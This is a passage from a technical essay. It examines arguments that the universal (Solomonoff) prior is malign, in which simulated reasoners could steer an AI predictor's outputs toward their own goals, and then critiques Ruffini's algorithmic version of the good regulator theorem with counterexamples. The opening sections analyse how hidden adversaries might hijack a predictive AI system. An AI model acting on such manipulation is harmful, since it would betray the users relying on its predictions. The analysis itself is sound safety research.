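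The substitute might also run the reasoners' own program. The reasoners' simulation of the substitute's user would then contain a simulation of themselves, which would always lag behind them. By the time the inner simulation reached the output they hoped to control, that output would already be in their past.

A commenter replies that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist answers that small errors may have large effects in a system that refers to itself, much as the thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing changes how the wing behaves despite filling almost none of the surrounding space.

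The objection is weaker when a user who somehow has access to the exact M consults it for the first time. The data gathered before then do not depend on M. If the user's world is otherwise computable, the reasoners can compute those data and what the user would do after each possible answer. From the second consultation on, the user's world may depend on M's earlier answers, which the reasoners can only estimate. But one serious error is enough for the argument. The reasoners would still have to judge which users give their program enough weight, and nobody has worked out how accurately they could do that.

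A computable substitute that penalises running time should give less weight to programs that simulate universes. Xu considers such a penalty a possible defence, but cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that even fast programs may be malign. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument for the prior being malign does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

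### Changing the prior

A different universal machine could easily reverse a difference of ten bits. The reasoners can exploit this by choosing users whose machines give the reasoners' universe a short program. Xu suggests that a user could respond by deriving the choice of machine from very precise historical data. Reasoners who lacked the computing power to simulate that history in detail would not know which machine to expect. The defence fails if they can simulate it with little computation, or if groups suited to different machines can coordinate.

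Wyeth used to think that if M gives serious weight to the possibility of interference, then so should we, and that this would not count as an attack. He now attributes the problem to M's prior, which does not assume that the data come from a predictor's sensors. Specifying that they come from a robot or a brain rather than from the inside of a star takes extra bits. Anyone who makes predictions already knows that their data come from a predictor, but in M the reasoners' hypothesis can specify much of this information in few bits because the reasoners consider only decision makers.

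A review posted below Xu's essay attributes the danger to the same cause. It argues that any sufficiently powerful reasoner is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. On this view, penalizing running time does not address the cause.

In the example, correcting the prior to consider only sequences that feed important decisions would shorten the direct hypothesis by 260 bits, to 270. The reasoners' program would still be up to 520 bits long, because it already uses that saving to select its target. M itself contains programs that apply such a restriction without any reasoners, and Wyeth notes that a program that can simply define intelligence doesn't need Adversaria. If the restriction takes fewer than 250 bits to specify, one of these programs outweighs the reasoners' program in the example. Defenders of Christiano's argument expect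 the restriction to be harder to specify than a simple universe in which intelligence evolves.

No one has written down such a restriction. Kosoy considers an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses, but warns that it might be very difficult to construct. Wyeth's post is the latest entry in abramdemski's list *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice.

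## Whether good regulation requires information about the world

The reasoners of the last section could steer a prediction only if they had enough information to single out their target. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication, has long had a similar claim about all controllers. Conant and Ashby (1970) claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, so making a model is necessary. If this held for shared information, we could infer from a controller's success alone that it contains information about its surroundings.

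### What the 1970 theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in a random state, a regulator gives a response, and the two together determine an outcome. For a thermostat, the state is the weather outside, the response is the heating power, and the outcome is the room temperature. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes have low entropy, Shannon's measure of unpredictability.

Suppose that in some state of the system the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the response whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would become more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator doesn't randomise at all. Its response is a function of the system's state, and this function is the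 "model".

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The function may give the same response in many different states. If one response leads to the same outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always gives that response, and its "model" contains no information about the system. The theorem also doesn't cover optimal regulators that are more complex than they need to be. Low entropy is a poor test of success, since a heater that keeps every room at exactly 45 degrees minimizes entropy even if that is the wrong temperature.

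John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He considers it false that a good regulator must model its system, if modeling means reconstructing the system's variables or structure from partial information. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many systems in artificial life research perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem concerns how an observer can interpret a successful regulator, not what the regulator contains.

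### Regulation as compression

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (October 2025) tries to give the old claim a firmer basis. Ruffini replaces entropy with complexity, and replaces the function from states to responses with shared information. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. The world's output over these steps is an N-bit string called the readout. All complexities below are for a machine that is also given N.

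Ruffini compares two runs of the world W, one with the regulator R and one with a null regulator that sends only zeros. Let a be the complexity of the readout with R, b its complexity with the null regulator, and Δ = b − a. Ruffini calls R a good regulator if Δ is positive, and says that R contains a model of W if I(W:R) is positive, up to a logarithmic error.

His main theorem limits the posterior probability of a pair (W,R) after we have seen the readout x with the regulator on.

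1. A fixed routine can decode a shortest program for the pair, simulate the interaction and print x. The pair therefore has prior weight 2^(−K(W,R)) and, by Bayes' rule and the coding theorem, a posterior probability of 2^(a − K(W,R)), up to a constant factor.
2. By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
3. A program that has W can simulate the run with the null regulator and print its readout. K(W) is therefore at least b, up to a constant.
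4. Substituting these into the exponent gives a − K(W,R) ≤ I(W:R) − Δ − K(R), up to a constant.
5. K(R) is never negative, so we can drop it. The posterior probability of the pair is then at most C·2^(I(W:R) − Δ).

Suppose the readout has a complexity of 1,000 bits with the regulator off and 20 bits with it on, so Δ is 980. Ignoring constants, the posterior probability is at most 2^(−80) for a pair that shares 900 bits and at most 2^(−970) for a pair that shares 10 bits. Ruffini reads this as exponential evidence for shared information, since each bit by which I(W:R) falls short of Δ halves the bound.

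The proof is correct, but its interpretation depends on step 5. A regulator can't share more bits with the world than the regulator itself contains, so I(W:R) is at most K(R), up to a constant. If we keep K(R) in the exponent, as Ruffini does in a remark on the proof, the shared bits can at best cancel the regulator's length. Every pair therefore has a posterior probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), however much its members share, though Ruffini does not say this. In the example, the probability of the pair that shares 900 bits can't exceed 2^(−980) either. Its weaker bound came from leaving out the regulator's length, which is at least 900 bits.

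Among pairs with the same K(W) and the same K(R), each additional shared bit doubles the posterior probability of the pair.

### Adding up the pairs

Ruffini then draws the stronger conclusion that, for every k, the probability that I(W:R) ≤ Δ − k is at most C′·2^(−k). With a gap of 980 bits, the probability that the world and the regulator share 880 bits or fewer would be at most about 2^(−100). We would need this claim to infer a world model from the regulator's success.

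He presents it as a consequence of the bound on each pair. But a bound on each pair does not bound their sum. In a lottery with 2^1000 tickets, for example, each ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but one of them must win. The following counterexample, which tests the claim, does not come from the literature.

Each string z of N = 1,000 bits defines a world that prints the next bit of z when it receives a 0 and prints a 0 when it receives a 1. The regulator sends 1 at every step. With the regulator on, the readout is 1,000 zeros, which has constant complexity because the machine is given N. With the regulator off, the readout is z, which has a complexity of about 1,000 bits for almost every z. The gap between the two complexities is therefore about 1,000 bits in almost all of these worlds. The regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it shares almost no information with any of them.

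According to the tail claim, all pairs that share so little should together have a posterior probability of about 2^(−1000). Each pair in this family does have a probability of about 2^(−1000), since describing it takes about 1,000 bits. But the family has 2^1000 members, so its total probability is a positive constant that doesn't shrink as N grows. For large N, the claim is false. (The strings z differ slightly in complexity, so to fix b exactly we take its most common value, which still leaves a constant share of the family.)

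Two more families have the same gap. In the second, the regulator also contains 1,000 random bits that it would send only if the readout included a 1, which never happens. In the third, the world prints a 1 exactly where the signal differs from z, so the regulator has to send z.

| World | Regulator | I(W:R) | K(W,R) | Number of pairs | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off switch | always sends 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 2^1000 | constant |
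| off switch | always sends 1, has 1,000 unused bits | 0 | 2,000 | 2^2000 | constant |
| compares signals with z | sends z | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2^1000 | constant |

With a gap of 1,000 bits, regulators that share no information with the world are therefore as probable, up to a constant factor, as those that share 1,000 bits. The second family shows that even a regulator known to be complex need not share that complexity with the world.

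The appendix to the 2025 version nearly contains the counterexample. It describes a world that prints zeros if the regulator's first signals are zeros, and otherwise prints a random string stored in its program. Ruffini uses it to show that a simple readout can occur without shared information. But the null regulator also sends zeros, so the readout is just as simple with the regulator off, and the gap is zero. If the world instead prints zeros when the first signals are ones, there is a gap, and the example refutes the tail claim.

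A second result in the appendix, that programs k bits longer than K(x) have a total posterior probability of at most about 2^(−k), contains a similar error. The proof shows that at most about 2^(L − K(x)) programs of length L print x. Each weighs 2^(−L), so their total weight is at most about 2^(−K(x)). Dividing by m(x), which is also about 2^(−K(x)), gives a constant, not the stated decay. The decay itself can also fail. For example, there are 2^N programs that read N bits, ignore them and print N zeros, and their total posterior probability is a constant.

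Ruffini also concludes that if W and R are drawn independently, the readout is exponentially unlikely to be simple with the regulator on and complex with it off. The off switch is a counterexample here too. A world with such a switch and a regulator that always sends 1 each have constant probability under the universal prior, and so does the pair.

In the revised version, published in *Entropy* in February 2026, Ruffini repeats the tail claim and the decay of long programs unchanged. He also proposes detecting agents in biological systems, or in simulations such as the Game of Life, by trying different boundaries between a candidate agent and its environment and choosing those that maximise Δ. By this criterion, a lever stuck in the position that silences a noise generator would qualify as an agent.

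### Objectives and compressors

Ruffini's third theorem is meant to show that a regulator behaves as if its objective were to minimise the complexity of the readout. The coding theorem implies that m gives the readout with the regulator on about 2^Δ times the probability of the readout with it off. A regulator that removes one bit of complexity satisfies this identity even if another could have removed 1,000, so the identity does not show that the regulator minimises anything. Ruffini describes the theorem as a representation and not a mechanism, and notes that every deterministic regulator trivially has a policy.

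For experiments, he suggests replacing K with the length of a compressed file and measuring the gap with the same compressor in both runs. But a compressor gives only an upper limit on complexity. Suppose that with the regulator off, a world prints 1,000 pseudorandom bits from a 50-bit program. An ordinary compressor would leave the output at about 1,000 bits, while its true complexity is at most 50. The measured gap could then be near 1,000 bits even though the whole world contains only 50, and step 3 of the proof would fail with the measured value of b.

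### How rare success has to be

The gap measures how much complexity a regulator removes, but an off switch can remove any amount. Shared information depends on how rare successful regulators are. The following bound, derived here from the properties of m and not taken from Ruffini, makes this precise.

Fix a test of success that a program can check, such as a readout of only zeros. For a given world W, add up the universal probabilities m(R) of all the regulators that pass, and suppose the total is at most 2^(−s). Then every regulator that passes satisfies

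I(W:R) ≥ s − K(s), up to a constant.

1. Give each successful regulator the value 2^s·m(R) and every other regulator zero. These values sum to at most one.
2. A program that has W and s can approximate them from below, because it can run W with each regulator and check the readout.
3. By dominance, a machine with W* and s as inputs can therefore describe any successful R in K(R) − s bits, up to a constant. Without s as an input, it needs at most K(s) more.
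4. So K(R|W*) is at most K(R) − s + K(s), and K(R) − K(R|W*) equals I(W:R).

The table applies the bound to three worlds with the same gap of about 1,000 bits. The second world prints zeros unless one of the first 100 signals differs from a random password, in which case it prints the bits of z from the first mismatch on. The figures leave out constants and use the simple code from the first section for K(s).

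| World | s | Least information a successful regulator shares |
|---|---|---|
| off switch | 0 | 0 |
| 100-bit password | 100 | 85 |
| compares signals with z | 1,000 | 979 |

Success therefore implies shared information when nearly all regulators fail, with simple regulators weighted more heavily than complex ones. To apply the bound, we have to know something about the task. s can't exceed the complexity of the simplest regulator that succeeds, so success at a task with a simple solution guarantees little shared information.

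Two results in Ruffini's appendix depend on similar restrictions on the world. The first assumes that each readout comes from exactly one sequence of signals, as in the world that compares signals with z. Random signals then lower the readout's complexity by Δ bits with probability at most 2^(1−Δ). The second assumes that the regulator can be computed from the world and the readout, in which case I(W:R) is at least K(R) − K(x), up to a logarithmic error. Off switches meet neither condition, since many signals and regulators lead to the same zeros.

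All these bounds concern the regulator's program, not what it stores in memory while it runs. Suppose the world sends the regulator each bit of z before the regulator has to match it. A program of a few bits can then send each bit back, whatever z is. Likewise, an AIXI-style learner can have a short program and still build a detailed model of its surroundings from its observations. A small I(W:R) therefore does not show that a successful system has no model.

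### Theorems that assume success across many tasks

Control theory has a rigorous result called the Internal Model Principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1975 and 1976. It assumes that a process outside the controller generates the disturbances and target values, and its classical form covers linear systems whose laws do not change over time. If a controller eliminates the error in the long run for a whole class of these signals, even when the system it controls changes slightly, the controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the signals.

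Suppose a room needs a constant 2 kilowatts of heat to stay at its target temperature. A controller that supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree below the target settles 2 degrees too low, because at the target it would supply no heat. An integrator removes this error by heating in proportion to the running total of past errors. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and the integrator then supplies exactly the heat required. This works for any constant heat loss because an integrator can hold a constant output without any error, which matches the dynamics of a constant disturbance.

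Ruffini points out that a simple on/off thermostat fails this standard, since it makes the temperature cycle around the target, but that it still counts as a regulator under his definition. He regards the Internal Model Principle as a special case of his framework, but the two measure different things. An integrator has a short program, so it shares at most a few bits with the world, which may be less than the logarithmic error in Ruffini's definition of a model. The principle still determines what those few bits must do. The integrator also finds the 2-kilowatt value by accumulating errors, rather than containing it in advance.

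Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a lever pays out 70% of the time. We repeatedly ask the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, "at most k payouts" and "more than k payouts", raising k each time. An agent that picks the goal it is more likely to achieve will switch from the second to the first when k reaches 70, so we can read the lever's probability from the switch without looking inside the agent.

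The off switch does not contradict this theorem, because a regulator that always sends 1 can achieve only one goal. Success in many worlds would not be enough to show that a regulator needs information about the world either, since this one succeeds in all 2^1000 worlds with an off switch. The tasks have to require different responses. If W in the bound above stands for a set of tasks, each new task raises s by one bit if it halves the remaining probability of success, and by nothing if every regulator that passed the earlier tasks also passes the new one.
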